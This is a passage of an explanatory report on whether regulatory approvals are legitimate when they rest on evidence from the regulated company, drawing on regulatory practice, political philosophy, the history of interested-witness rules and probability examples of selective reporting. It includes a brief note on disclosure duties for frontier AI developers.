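# The legitimacy of regulatory decisions that rest on the regulated party's own evidence

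## Why regulators depend on the companies they regulate for evidence

In the United States and the European Union, a company may not sell a new medicine, pesticide or food additive until a public authority has agreed that the product is safe enough. The authority seldom runs the safety tests itself. The company tests the product, or pays a laboratory to do so, and sends in the results. Officials read them, ask questions and decide. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that it "does not develop or test products".

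A company that wants to sell a new weed killer might submit a few hundred studies, which it commissioned and paid for, to show that the product does not cause cancer. If the authority believes the studies, farmers start spraying and the company stands to earn a great deal. Someone who lives beside a sprayed field may fairly ask whose decision this was, because the officials who signed it learned nearly everything they knew about the product from the party with the most to gain. When does a decision made this way still count as a legitimate public decision?

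In this report, the regulated party is the company whose product or conduct the decision concerns. When it seeks an approval, it is also called the applicant, and the file of studies and analyses it submits is called the dossier.

### The case for making the company test

The company has the product and knows it better than anyone else. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, grant that officials and academics can learn as much as industry about general matters, such as how air pollutants affect human health. Officials and academics know less than the firm about a particular product or factory. The firm learns about these in the ordinary course of business, from its own tests, complaints from customers and workers, and running the process every day.

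The best example Coglianese and his co-authors give is an FDA investigation that failed. David Kessler, who headed the agency in the 1990s, wanted to build a case for regulating tobacco and assigned one of its chemistry laboratories to prove that manufacturers were adding nicotine to cigarettes. The staff repeated their tests on tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times, almost around the clock, and got nothing they could use. They then spent weeks looking for particles of mica that might have been a source of added nicotine, again without success. Kessler soon found far better information inside the industry. The example supports going to companies for evidence but gives little reason to trust them, since the tobacco companies had known of the dangers of smoking for decades and had kept quiet. Coglianese and his co-authors warn regulators against relying on all, or perhaps even most,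 of what industry volunteers.

A chemical company's first advantage over outsiders is that it knows what is in its product. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) describes how the US National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, tried to find out how much toxicity testing existed for hundreds of chemicals. The council left some out because it could not establish their composition, and it found no data on human exposure for 36% of those it studied. Lawmakers created part of the company's advantage, because a product's composition is often a trade secret and, as Wagner observes, confidentiality is a legal construct. A legislature could make testing easier for outsiders by narrowing that confidentiality.

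Timing is another reason to rely on the company's own testing. A manufacturer that finds a problem early can change the design or drop the product. The US National Toxicology Program, which tests chemicals at public expense, took about six to eight years to test a single substance when Wagner wrote. By the time such results appear, the product may be too established to alter cheaply.

Then there is the cost. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens' Initiative* (2017), a reply to more than a million people who had called for a ban on the weed killer glyphosate and for publicly commissioned studies, sets out the official reasoning. Taxpayers should not fund studies that will help a company put its product on the market. Each study costs between several thousand and several million euros, and a dossier can hold several hundred of them. At an assumed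 average of €100,000, a dossier of 300 studies would come to €30 million for one substance. American dossiers are also large: Moore, McCarroll-Butler and colleagues, in *How Protective to the Environment is the Pesticide Risk Assessment*, put the usual requirement for a pesticide at 100 studies or more. (Four of the six authors worked for Syngenta, which makes pesticides.)

Wagner cites the legal scholar John Applegate for the view that making manufacturers pay for testing is fair and efficient. It is fair because the people who benefit from a chemical pay to find out what harm it does. It is efficient because the chemical's price then includes the cost of testing, and because a manufacturer will withdraw a barely useful product rather than pay for expensive research.

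This settles who should pay, but not who should choose the laboratory, agree the design of the study and see the results first. The Health and Environment Alliance (HEAL), a campaign group, pointed out that the citizens behind the glyphosate initiative had asked for industry to keep paying for the studies but stop commissioning them. The Commission replied that public authorities might struggle to commission so many. This argument about administrative capacity is weaker than the one about money, because it does not apply to public commissioning for a few disputed or widely used substances, which the Commission itself was prepared to propose as an exception.

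The remaining reason is the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is insufficient. Suppose an authority has three studies of a solvent. One suggests liver damage, another finds none, and the third is too small to show anything. Together they don't establish whether the solvent is safe. On this same evidence, the company may not sell the solvent if it bears the burden of proof, but can keep selling it if the authority does.

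A drug maker must demonstrate that its product is safe and effective, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) states that a pesticide applicant has the burden of supporting its registration with studies that meet the agency's requirements. Wagner's account of American liability law shows what can happen when the burden does not fall on the company. People who believed that a chemical had made them ill had to produce the research linking the two. A manufacturer that had done no research could generally escape liability, while one that had looked for a hazard and found it had supplied its opponents with evidence. Wagner reports that there was no toxicity research on more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. Later work by Wagner (2004) describes the same lack of research under regulatory statutes that do not require firms to assess the harm they may cause.

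When the burden of proof is on the company, it cannot sell its product without studies, so it has a strong incentive to produce them. As a side effect, a rule meant to protect the public from untested products leaves the authority relying on the applicant's own evidence. Critics object to this reliance. In Greenpeace's *Commission rejects demands of StopGlyphosate citizens initiative*, the group's EU food policy director, Franziska Achterberg, warned that the Commission would keep losing citizens' trust as long as it left testing to manufacturers. But her complaint is about who controls the tests, and an authority could address it without moving the burden of proof. If a public body chose the laboratories, the applicant would still be the one to lose when the results were bad or inconclusive.

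### What a company hands over

Companies give regulators more than finished studies, and what an authority can check depends on what it receives.

Raw data are the individual measurements and observations from a test. EPA expects pesticide applicants to submit all of them so that its staff can verify the reported results. Test results are what the company reports finding after it processes the data. FDA reviewers, for instance, evaluate the results of laboratory, animal and human trials that manufacturers have run.

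A company may also judge what the results mean. American food law requires approval for new additives but exempts ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe for their intended use. A manufacturer may decide that its own ingredient qualifies for this exemption, and according to the FDA, it does not have to notify the agency. A company's employees may also do the regulator's work, as when Boeing employees check the company's aircraft on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration.

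If officials have the raw data, they can redo the statistics and may come to a different answer. If they have only a summary of results, they can criticise the method but have to trust the numbers. If they have only the company's conclusion that an ingredient is safe, they can do little except ask for the studies behind it. Where the company's own staff carry out the checks, the authority mostly supervises people, and its protection against a bad decision is only as good as that supervision. A single approval can involve all four situations, so a reader learns little from the statement that a regulator "relied on industry data".

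### Approvals, rules and disclosure duties

Public authorities also use the evidence they receive in different ways. Nobody may sell new drugs or the riskiest medical devices, such as mechanical heart valves, until an authority approves them. The applicant has to make its case first, so submitting too little evidence hurts the applicant.

A rule, such as a performance standard for microwave ovens or x-ray machines, limits conduct that is otherwise free, and the authority has to justify the limit. Coglianese and colleagues describe how the US road safety regulator set out to write a new tyre standard after a series of blowouts in Firestone tyres. It needed to know how far heat, under-inflation, poor tyre design or the vehicles themselves had caused the tyres to fail. They quote Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, who observed that the experts who could deal with the key questions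 in making tyre standards were in industry. The regulator depends on companies as much as it would in an approval, but it has less leverage. An applicant has to provide evidence to get approval, whereas a company facing a possible rule may gain by saying nothing, because missing evidence weakens the authority's case.

Under a disclosure duty, a company must report to the regulator but does not need its approval. An American firm that wants to sell a dietary supplement containing certain new ingredients must send the FDA a safety notification at least 75 days beforehand. The agency does not approve the supplement, though it can act later if safety concerns arise. Some reporting duties can resemble an approval process. Makers of a new infant formula must make a submission to the FDA 90 days before they market it. The FDA reviews the submission and can object, but it does not call the result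 an approval.

In the United States, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly face disclosure duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California trusts developers to design their own safeguards but lets government bodies verify their claims. At the federal level, the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up voluntary access to models before release and authorises no mandatory licensing, although some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. A draft Senate bill,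 reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), would come closer to an approval system by giving the federal government the power to block unsafe models.

### Independent evidence and independent assessment

When an authority calls its review independent, it usually means that its own staff evaluated the studies, which the company may have carried out itself. Such a review is an independent assessment, but the evidence is independent only if it comes from someone the company neither controls nor pays. Data from a laboratory that a public body chose and paid out of a general levy on industry would still qualify, because the public body would be the laboratory's client.

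Most of the safeguards that EPA describes for pesticide data are forms of independent assessment. Its staff evaluate each study and verify that the experiment followed the guidelines and an approved protocol. They audit laboratories for compliance with good laboratory practice, a set of quality standards for running and recording tests. They also read the published literature, which can provide independent evidence, including on effects that the applicant's studies may not cover. When a published study contradicts the applicant's, EPA asks whether differences in design or environmental conditions explain the conflict, or whether one study is more reliable. If this does not settle the matter, the agency may require the applicant to provide more data, so the evidence that resolves the conflict can also come from the company.

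Good assessment cannot make up for missing evidence. Suppose a company runs ten rat studies on a chemical and submits only the seven that went well. A careful reviewer may find a wrong dose or a miscounted tumour in any of the seven, but may find no sign in them that the other three exist. A university laboratory that tested the same chemical might find the problem seen in those three without knowing about the company's studies.

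Regulators must also assess independent evidence. EPA cautions that many published studies lack the information it would need to evaluate the quality of their data thoroughly. An eight-page academic paper can be harder to check than a company study submitted with all its measurements. A regulator comparing two such studies may have to weigh one's independence from the company against the other's openness to checking.

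Public bodies produce some evidence themselves. The FDA tests batches of certain biological products, such as vaccines, to monitor quality, but leaves clinical trials to the manufacturer. The European Commission cites the National Toxicology Program as a model of publicly commissioned research, but says it can cover only a limited number of substances of public concern. For everything else, regulators rely mostly on the company's dossier. *Equal Treatment for Regulatory Science*, a law article, calls private science the main and sometimes the only input to decisions on public health and safety, and argues that some of it lacks important scientific safeguards. When private science is the only input, the officials' own scrutiny is the only independent part of the decision.

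## What makes a regulatory decision legitimate

People call a regulatory decision legitimate to mean that it follows the law, that the public supports it, or that the officials had the right to make it. Officials who approve a weed killer based on its maker's studies may have fully followed the law and may have most of the public behind them. A woman who lives beside a sprayed field can accept both points and still ask what right they had to decide for her.

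A decision is legally valid if the authority had the power to make it and took the steps the law requires. It has public acceptance if the people subject to it believe the authority is entitled to decide and go along with the result. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in this second sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he held that every system of authority rests on people's belief in it. Normative legitimacy is a moral right to decide for others, which an authority can have or lack regardless of what people believe.

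A decision often has some of these qualities without the others. A court may annul a careful and popular decision because the agency forgot to publish a notice. An agency may review a vaccine thoroughly and in public, and half the country may still not believe it. Another agency may follow every legal step and do well in opinion polls although none of its staff have opened the files. People trust that agency because they assume its staff read what companies submit. The political theorist David Beetham, whom the same encyclopedia entry quotes, argued that people's belief in a power is not enough to make it legitimate, and that it is legitimate only if it can be justified in terms of what they believe. The agency fails that test because it does not meet the public's own standards.

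When a regulator permits a farmer to spray, it also decides for the neighbour, because the permission changes what she may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes political authority as, among other things, a power to impose duties, including a duty not to interfere. Once the farmer may lawfully spray, the neighbour may not block his tractor. The entry separates this practical authority from the theoretical authority of a doctor, whose diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe something. A regulator needs some of both, because its scientists have to be worth believing about the product and the agency needs the right to settle what everyone may do. Being correct about toxicology does not give it that right, just as medical skill does not entitle a doctor to order a stranger into hospital.

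### Participation, results and procedure

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2003) describes two sources of such a right in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, and says that modern democracies combine them. Input legitimacy comes from participation, with government responding to what the governed want. Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve the problems people have in common. Scharpf allows for trade-offs between them but denies that success in one can fully make up for failure in the other.

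Voters don't elect the head of a medicines agency, so in Scharpf's account the participation behind an approval comes from legislation. Elected politicians set the agency's purposes and the means it may use, and they can reverse its choices or end its independence. This makes reliance on the regulated party's evidence somewhat harder to justify, because an agency that parliament has told to find out whether pesticides are safe doesn't do so by passing on the manufacturer's opinion.

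Scharpf adds that the need for justification grows with what is at stake. A policy that interferes with life, liberty or property needs a stronger defence than one that improves general welfare without hurting anyone much. An agency therefore needs a much stronger justification for taking a manufacturer's word on whether a pesticide causes cancer than for taking its word on the shade of a road paint.

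Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, add the quality of the process that turns the public's demands into policy as a criterion for legitimacy. They judge it by whether officials have to account for what they do, whether outsiders can see how they do it, and whether the process is open to the groups concerned. These standards can conflict, as when an agency opens its process and mostly companies take part. They argue that good procedure cannot make up for bad results or a lack of participation, but that bad procedure casts doubt on both the results and the participation.

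Procedure matters more than usual in product approvals because the results arrive late. A chemical's effect on cancer rates, for example, may take decades to appear. When the decision is made, the best available forecast of the results is usually the company's dossier. An official who defends an approval by its expected benefits is therefore relying on the same evidence, which gives a critic who doubts that evidence no reason to be satisfied.

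### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is justified by its usefulness to the people it directs. It is normally justified if they are likely to act better on reasons they already have, such as wanting to recover from an illness, by following it than by deciding for themselves.

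Suppose a patient finds a suitable blood pressure drug six times in ten when she chooses from the manufacturers' leaflets, and nine times in ten when she chooses only from drugs the regulator has approved. On Raz's view, she has good reason to let the regulator's list replace her own judgement, and it does not matter that the regulator learned most of what it knows from manufacturers.

The authority's directives should also rest on reasons that apply to the people it directs, so a minister who approves a drug to protect jobs in his constituency does not serve patients in this sense. People should settle some matters for themselves, such as whom to marry, even if they do it badly. In *The Service Conception*, Kirby asks whether Raz needs a further condition, that people reliably believe the authority meets the others. If so, an excellent regulator that works in secret may have no authority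 over a patient who cannot tell it from a poor one.

The service conception faces a problem when the regulator approves whatever manufacturers recommend. Patients would then do just as well by following the manufacturers, so the regulator contributes nothing. If the recommendations are good, the conception seems to imply that the manufacturers have the authority instead, but few people would accept that a drug maker has a right to decide which drugs are on sale.

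Several philosophers object that views like Raz's confuse knowing best with having the right to rule. Hershovitz (2003) argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's test does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Raz has replied that the charge of confusion shows only that knowledge is not sufficient for political authority, and that knowledge may still be necessary. That reply seems right for regulators. An agency that understands nothing about pesticides has a poor claim to decide on them, but understanding them best does not give a company a claim to do so.

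According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political philosopher Cristina Lafont holds that those in power owe each citizen a justification, and that nobody has to defer blindly to others merely because those others have found the correct answer. John Rawls made a related demand for reasons that all reasonable citizens could share, but he applied it mainly to constitutional questions and basic justice, so it covers a pesticide approval only indirectly, and less easily than Lafont's does.

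People can ask that a regulatory decision be contestable, meaning that somebody who works for neither the company nor the agency can see the grounds for it and challenge them. Not every citizen can be expected to follow a toxicology report, but contestability benefits even those who never read a page, because a university toxicologist can read the file for them. Outside experts can't do this if the studies are trade secrets.

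### Accuracy and capture

A legitimate decision can be wrong. If a drug has a side effect that strikes one patient in 50,000, a trial of 3,000 people is unlikely to reveal it. Officials who approved the drug after a careful and open review would have decided differently had they known about the side effect, but they still had the right to approve it. An official who approves drugs by tossing a coin will often be correct, but those decisions are not legitimate and nobody is obliged to respect them.

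Legitimacy is also different from freedom from regulatory capture, in which industry turns regulation to its own advantage at the public's expense. Tai's *Harnessing Industry Influence* criticises the concept of capture for failing to separate industry's influence from the harm it does. Companies pay to produce information partly because they hope to influence the outcome. An agency that denies them influence may write rules closer to what the public wants, but it learns less. Tai proposes that regulation start out tilted against industry, so that companies have to provide information to reduce the tilt. The burden of proof in an approval already works somewhat like this, since a company can't get approval until it has produced its studies.

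An agency with incorruptible staff can still lack the means to check the evidence it receives. Two toxicologists who have to review forty dossiers by December will take most of the numbers on trust, even if no company has captured them. Conversely, an agency with full access to the raw data can treat an industry leniently because its staff hope to work there. The case against relying on company evidence is appealing partly because it does not require an accusation of bad faith.

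### The case against reliance

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A decision that binds people must be the authority's own judgement, on grounds that the people affected can examine.
2. An authority that cannot check the evidence can only endorse or refuse the company's conclusion.
3. Nobody may judge their own case.

Therefore, an approval that rests on evidence the authority cannot check is not legitimate.

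Officials who grant approval based on evidence they cannot check are adopting the company's conclusion instead of exercising the authority's own judgement. This is a failure even without the rule against judging one's own case. The rule explains why the failure is worse here than when officials accept an unchecked report from a disinterested university, since the company profits from the conclusion they adopt. The argument does not apply to company evidence that the authority can check.

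The demand for the authority's own judgement is hard to meet because everyone, experts included, takes most of what they know from other people. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes this as having good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe something. Its main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places analysed them. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. It is unreasonable to expect a pesticide official to vouch personally for several hundred studies if no physicist could do so for that one result.

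But Hardwig makes an exception that weakens this defence. A layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert whose interest in the outcome prejudices his testimony. Such an interest matters less among peers, because they can test each other's arguments and will find out who is biased. A regulator can therefore limit the damage from a company's interest by hiring people who can test the company's work. If it takes the work on trust, it is in the layperson's position, and the company's interest is a good reason not to defer. The physicists also had a safeguard that regulators often lack, in that one of them expected another group to find a considerably better technique within three years.

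Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that thinking for oneself remains an appropriate ideal for experts. Regulators are a good example. A citizen who hears that both the manufacturer and the agency consider a product safe will take this for two opinions, but there is only one if the agency has just passed on the manufacturer's view.

Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that experts depend on one another but rejects Hardwig's claim that an expert's say-so gives the listener no evidence about the matter itself. On Almassi's view, a company's report is some evidence, but its strength depends on how far an interested party can be trusted. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, sees a dilemma for public decision-makers, who must depend on experts but close off debate when they defer to them. Publishing the grounds for a decision eases this dilemma,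 because officials can trust an expert on a point they cannot test, admit that they are doing so, and leave others to dispute it. Officials therefore need not check everything themselves, but they should be able to give a reason for believing the evidence other than that the company sent it.

Regulators decide much more than whether to endorse or refuse. Suppose a company reports that a drug damages the liver in three patients out of 10,000. The authority judges whether that risk is acceptable, and may reject it for a headache pill but accept it for a cancer drug. The authority also chooses which questions the company must answer and how strong the proof must be, and it can approve a lower dose or limit the approval to three years.

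Fisher (1998), in *Risk, Expertise and Judicial Review*, contrasts two models of the expert agency in American law. In the rationalist model, the agency finds facts within precise limits set by the legislature. In the deliberative model, it solves complex problems in the public interest, using analysis to inform its discussions. Fisher argues that the rationalist model doesn't fit what risk regulators have to do. If she is right, an agency that takes its facts from a company still has much to decide.

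How well public debate over a safety limit protects people depends on the accuracy of the company's evidence. Suppose the regulator will accept up to five cases of liver damage in 10,000 patients, and the drug's true rate is eight. If the company reports three, the drug passes, and the debate over whether the limit should be five or four has made no difference.

The rule that nobody may judge their own case goes back to Roman law, but Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls it a misleading half-truth. Public law often makes officials the judges of their own powers, and Vermeule argues that people who design institutions are sometimes right to put other goods ahead of impartiality. Courts also recognise a rule of necessity, which lets judges with an interest in a case hear it if virtually every other judge has the same interest and the case could not otherwise go ahead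 (Bayer, 2007, *The Rule of Necessity*).

Neither point helps a company much. Vermeule is writing about officials and public institutions, which answer to voters, legislatures or courts in ways that a manufacturer does not. The argument from necessity holds only as long as there is no alternative, and the European Commission was prepared to have public bodies commission studies in exceptional cases. A better defence is that the company is a witness. Parties routinely give evidence in their own cases, and the rule only forbids them to decide those cases. This defence works as long as somebody else decides, which again depends on whether officials can check the evidence.

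A more radical reply is that a decision needs only good results to be legitimate. On this view, if 198 of 200 approved pesticides turn out to be harmless, it doesn't matter how officials read the files. One objection is that someone has to determine which products are harmless, and if the companies monitor their own products, the record of success is open to the same doubts as the dossiers. Another adapts an objection that Rawls and Jeremy Waldron raised against utilitarian accounts of legitimacy, that they convince only those who stand to gain. The people living near the two harmful products did not get a good result, but officials can at least offer them an honest account of how they reached the decision.

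Judging legitimacy by procedure alone also has a problem because, as the philosopher David Estlund points out, tossing a coin is fair too. It seems best to require both a decent process and a reasonable chance of getting the answer right.

### Three imagined regulators

Suppose a company applies to sell a new wood preservative in three countries. The product is safe, and all three regulators approve it, so their decisions are equally accurate.

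An official might sign an honest and correct dossier without opening it. The argument against reliance concerns evidence that an authority cannot check, so strictly it does not apply to her, because she could have checked. But she exercised no judgement and would have signed a false dossier just as readily, so the conclusion ought to cover evidence that an authority has not bothered to check as well. Someone who cares only about results may excuse this one signature, but a policy of signing dossiers unread is harder to excuse. If ten in every hundred applications concern dangerous products, her office lets all ten through, the same result as having no office. And if fear of lawsuits keeps dangerous products from ever reaching her, the country could abolish the signature and tell the public plainly that companies decide for themselves.

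The agency's reviewer studies everything the company sends him. He redoes the statistics, finds an error, lowers the permitted concentration and publishes his reasons. But the company ran forty studies and sent him thirty-four. He cannot tell this from the file, so he has not checked how the company chose which studies to send. If legitimacy required an authority to check everything, his approval would be illegitimate, and so would practically every approval ever given.

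A regulator that relies on a company's evidence can reasonably be judged by what it did about the risk that studies were missing from the file. It can make companies register studies before they start, penalise them for hiding any, look for independent evidence, and state in its decision that it saw only what the company submitted. It can also publish a list of the submitted studies, so that a technician who worked on a missing one might notice. If the regulator does these things, it has reasons to trust the file that do not come from the company, and its approval is legitimate even though it could still be wrong. If it does none of them, it is taking the company's word that the file is complete, and to that extent the objection to relying on the company's evidence still applies.

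The tester distrusts companies and sends the dossier back. Her agency exposes ten rats to the preservative for a year, sees no tumours and approves it. The evidence is independent, the judgement is her own and the company had no part in it, so the three premises give no reason to fault her approval. But suppose the preservative had caused tumours in one rat in twenty. The chance of all ten rats staying healthy would have been 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so her test would probably have missed the danger. With a hundred rats, that chance would have been below 1%. On Raz's account, people would do better to follow the reader, even though the reader relies on company studies. To explain what is wrong with the tester's approval, the argument needs a further premise, that the authority must be competent. She does have one advantage over the signer, because anyone who reads her report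 can see that she used ten rats and tell her that this was too few.

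## How much an interested party's word is worth

A company that vouches for its own product is a witness with a stake in the outcome, and English courts once barred such witnesses. According to the law review essay *The Common Law Prohibition on Party Testimony*, from about 1600 to 1850 no one with an interest in the result of a civil case could testify, including the parties themselves. If a cart ran over a pedestrian, neither she nor the driver could tell the court how it had happened.

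### The rule against interested witnesses

Jeffrey Gilbert, who wrote an eighteenth-century treatise on evidence, defended the rule against testimony from interested witnesses on the ground that people put their own benefit before the good of the world. Barring them from testifying was meant to keep them from committing perjury. Oddly, the rule excluded a man who stood to gain a few dollars but not one who merely felt bound in honour to help the side that called him. According to Simon Greenleaf's American treatise of 1842, the second man could testify, and the jury would decide how far to believe him.

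The philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham, in *Rationale of judicial evidence, specially applied to English practice* (1827), argued that courts should exclude evidence only when the delay and expense of getting it were likely to outweigh its value. He thought a witness's interest in the outcome called for caution but never justified refusing to hear the testimony. Bentham's *Works, Volume VI* (1843) calls exclusion "a False Security against Deception". Instead, he proposed safeguards including written instructions for weighing suspicious evidence and a record of the cases in which a court had received it.

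The UK Parliament adopted this view in stages. The *Evidence Act 1843* admitted interested witnesses other than the parties themselves, on the principle that those who decide a case should have full information and judge for themselves whom to believe. The Solicitor-General complained to Parliament that the old law had admitted interested witnesses when their testimony was worth little and excluded them when it was most needed. The *Evidence Act 1851* then admitted the parties too. American states abolished the rule against interested witnesses between the late 1840s and the 1890s.

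Opponents of the 1851 change feared a flood of perjury. Lord Brougham, a former Lord Chancellor, replied in the UK Parliament that courts already relied on the parties' own word in a more dangerous form, the affidavit, a sworn written statement that a party prepared in private with a lawyer's help and on which nobody cross-examined him. Even an honest man with a conscientious lawyer, Brougham said, would "pick and choose his way through the case". In open court, the other side could question him and give its own account. Brougham also had evidence from the county courts, where parties could already testify. Of the 46 judges who replied to a survey, 45 said the practice worked well.

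A dossier is more like an affidavit than testimony in open court. The company prepares it in private with expert help, and usually no opponent has test results of its own. Brougham's argument supports letting the company give evidence, but his confidence in the result depended on questioning and contrary evidence, which a regulator has to supply.

His reform also left jurors to weigh testimony, and they may be bad at it. The legal historian George Fisher, in *The jury's rise as lie detector*, notes that there is little evidence that ordinary people can tell truth from lies much better than chance. Jurors often have only a stranger's face and manner to go on, while regulators can at least demand laboratory records.

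### How a listener can allow for an interest

Philosophers treated interest as a reason for doubt long before Bentham. John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), told readers to consider how many witnesses there are, how honest and skilled they are, whether their story is consistent and whether anyone contradicts it. He also named interest as something that can lead one person to misreport another. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), listed it among the grounds for suspecting testimony, along with doubtful character and too much hesitation or vehemence. Hume thought we believe witnesses because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts. It follows that we should believe them less where experience has taught us otherwise.

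This advice is hard to apply to a toxicologist, because most listeners cannot tell whether the story is coherent. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two specialists who disagree. The layperson can watch them argue and see who has answers to the other's points. She can also find out how many other experts agree with each, compare their qualifications and reputations, look for interests and biases, and check how often each has been right before. *Expertise and public policy*, a guide from the Parliament of Australia's library, gives policy makers much the same questions.

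An expert's interests are among the easier things for an outsider to discover. Goldman holds that a layperson with nothing else to go on is justified in trusting an unbiased expert more than a clearly biased one. Bias can influence even a sincere opinion. For example, an expert whom defence lawyers regularly hire depends on performing well for the defence. The comparison helps much less when both experts have an interest or a whole field shares a bias, as is often the case.

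Goldman suggests that track records may be the best guide, because claims that only experts can assess today may become easy to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Track records are more useful for judging a company's promise that a painkiller will act within twenty minutes than its promise that a weed killer will not cause cancer, since the answer about cancer may take thirty years to emerge and may never be obvious to the people who fall ill. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, questions whether assessing experts, by track record or otherwise, reliably leaves laypeople with better justified beliefs.

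### One pass in twenty tries

The likelihood ratio measures how much a report should change someone's mind about a claim. It is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the report is worthless as evidence, because it was just as likely either way.

Suppose a regulator thinks, from experience with similar products, that a new one has a 70% chance of being safe. A test passes 90% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones. The company announces that it will run the test once, does so, and reports a pass. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. The odds of safety were 7 to 3 before the test. Multiplying them by 9 gives 63 to 3, or 21 to 1, which is a probability of about 95%.

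Suppose the company may run the test five times and show the regulator one pass. If an unsafe product has a 90% chance of failing each run, it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of failing all five, so the company has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass to show. A safe product will almost certainly pass at least once. With twenty runs, even an unsafe product usually will too.

| Runs the company may make | Chance that a safe product gives a pass to show | Chance that an unsafe product does | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the product is safe |
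|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.95 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 41% | 2.4 | 0.85 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 88% | 1.14 | 0.73 |

After twenty runs, a pass raises the regulator's probability that the product is safe from 0.70 to 0.73. Among 1,000 such products, 300 of them unsafe, a single run of the test on each would let about 30 unsafe ones through, compared with about 264 for twenty runs.

The company ran the test properly and truthfully reported that the product passed, but the regulator does not know how many runs it took to get a pass.

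A complete log of the runs restores the lost information. Each pass in the log multiplies the odds of safety by 9, and each failure divides them by 9. The probability of safety falls to about 0.3% with one pass and four failures, and rises above 99.9% with four passes and one failure. In both cases the company did five runs, and without the log it could have submitted the same evidence, a single pass.

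Secrecy about the number of runs also hurts companies that behave well. Suppose the regulator thinks it equally likely that a company ran the test once or up to twenty times. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 and raises the probability of safety to only 0.82. If the company really did run the test once, its pass justifies a probability of 0.95, but the regulator can't assign that figure without a log it believes.

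The example assumes that the runs are independent, so each one is a new chance to pass. A company gains nothing by repeating a test that its unsafe product will always fail, for example because the product kills any rat at the tested dose. Selection does the most damage where results vary by chance, as they do in small studies of rare effects.

By the same arithmetic, an agency's agreement makes a company's claim more believable only to the extent that the agency would have caught a false one. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds nothing to his word, however many of them there are. He shows that this also holds for followers who sometimes disagree with the guru, if they are as likely to accept his false beliefs as his true ones. If an agency endorses 80% of companies' correct safety claims and 80% of their incorrect ones, its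 endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1. If it endorses 80% of the correct claims and 20% of the incorrect ones, the ratio is 4.

### Four ways evidence can mislead

A company might lie about its results, for example by finding tumours in nine rats and reporting two. Regulators can guard against this by checking the report against the raw data, inspecting laboratories and punishing false statements. Good laboratory practice grew out of scandals over fabricated and falsified studies.

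In selective reporting, as in the example of the twenty runs, a company submits accurate results but withholds the others. The safeguard is to require companies to register studies before they start, and to make that requirement hard to avoid. If a company can run a quick pilot study without registering it, and then register studies only of the products that did well, it is still selecting results, but at an earlier stage.

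A company can also choose a test design that is unlikely to find the harm. It might use a strain of rat that seldom develops the tumour in question, give low doses or end the study early. Suppose its choice of rat lets 60% of unsafe products pass the test instead of 10%. One pass then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and raises the probability of safety to 0.78, even if the company ran the test once and logged it perfectly. The authority can guard against this by setting the design, or by approving it before the study begins. Standard protocols provide part of this safeguard. But the philosopher of science Kevin Elliott argues in *Standardized Study Designs, Value Judgments, and Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research* (2016) that they leave many judgements open and can hide value judgements. They can also become outdated, so a company may comply fully with a protocol that no longer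 reflects current science.

Finally, a company can choose a convenient question. It might commission excellent studies of whether a chemical causes cancer in adults and none of whether it harms a developing foetus. Even if the studies are honest, complete and well designed, a regulator would learn almost nothing about the foetus from them. The regulator therefore has to decide which questions a dossier must answer, and it should let outsiders propose questions its staff have missed. This is perhaps the hardest of the four to guard against, since officials can't list effects nobody has thought of.

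A regulator can't substitute one of these safeguards for another. Someone can invent the numbers in a properly registered study, and an audit that confirms the numbers are real won't show that a different strain of rat would have fallen ill.

### When a company reports bad news

An interest can also make a statement more believable, if the statement goes against that interest. A drug maker loses by saying that its own drug damages the liver, so the usual reason for doubting the company is absent. On the same reasoning, American federal courts may admit an unavailable witness's past statement if it was so damaging to the witness that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

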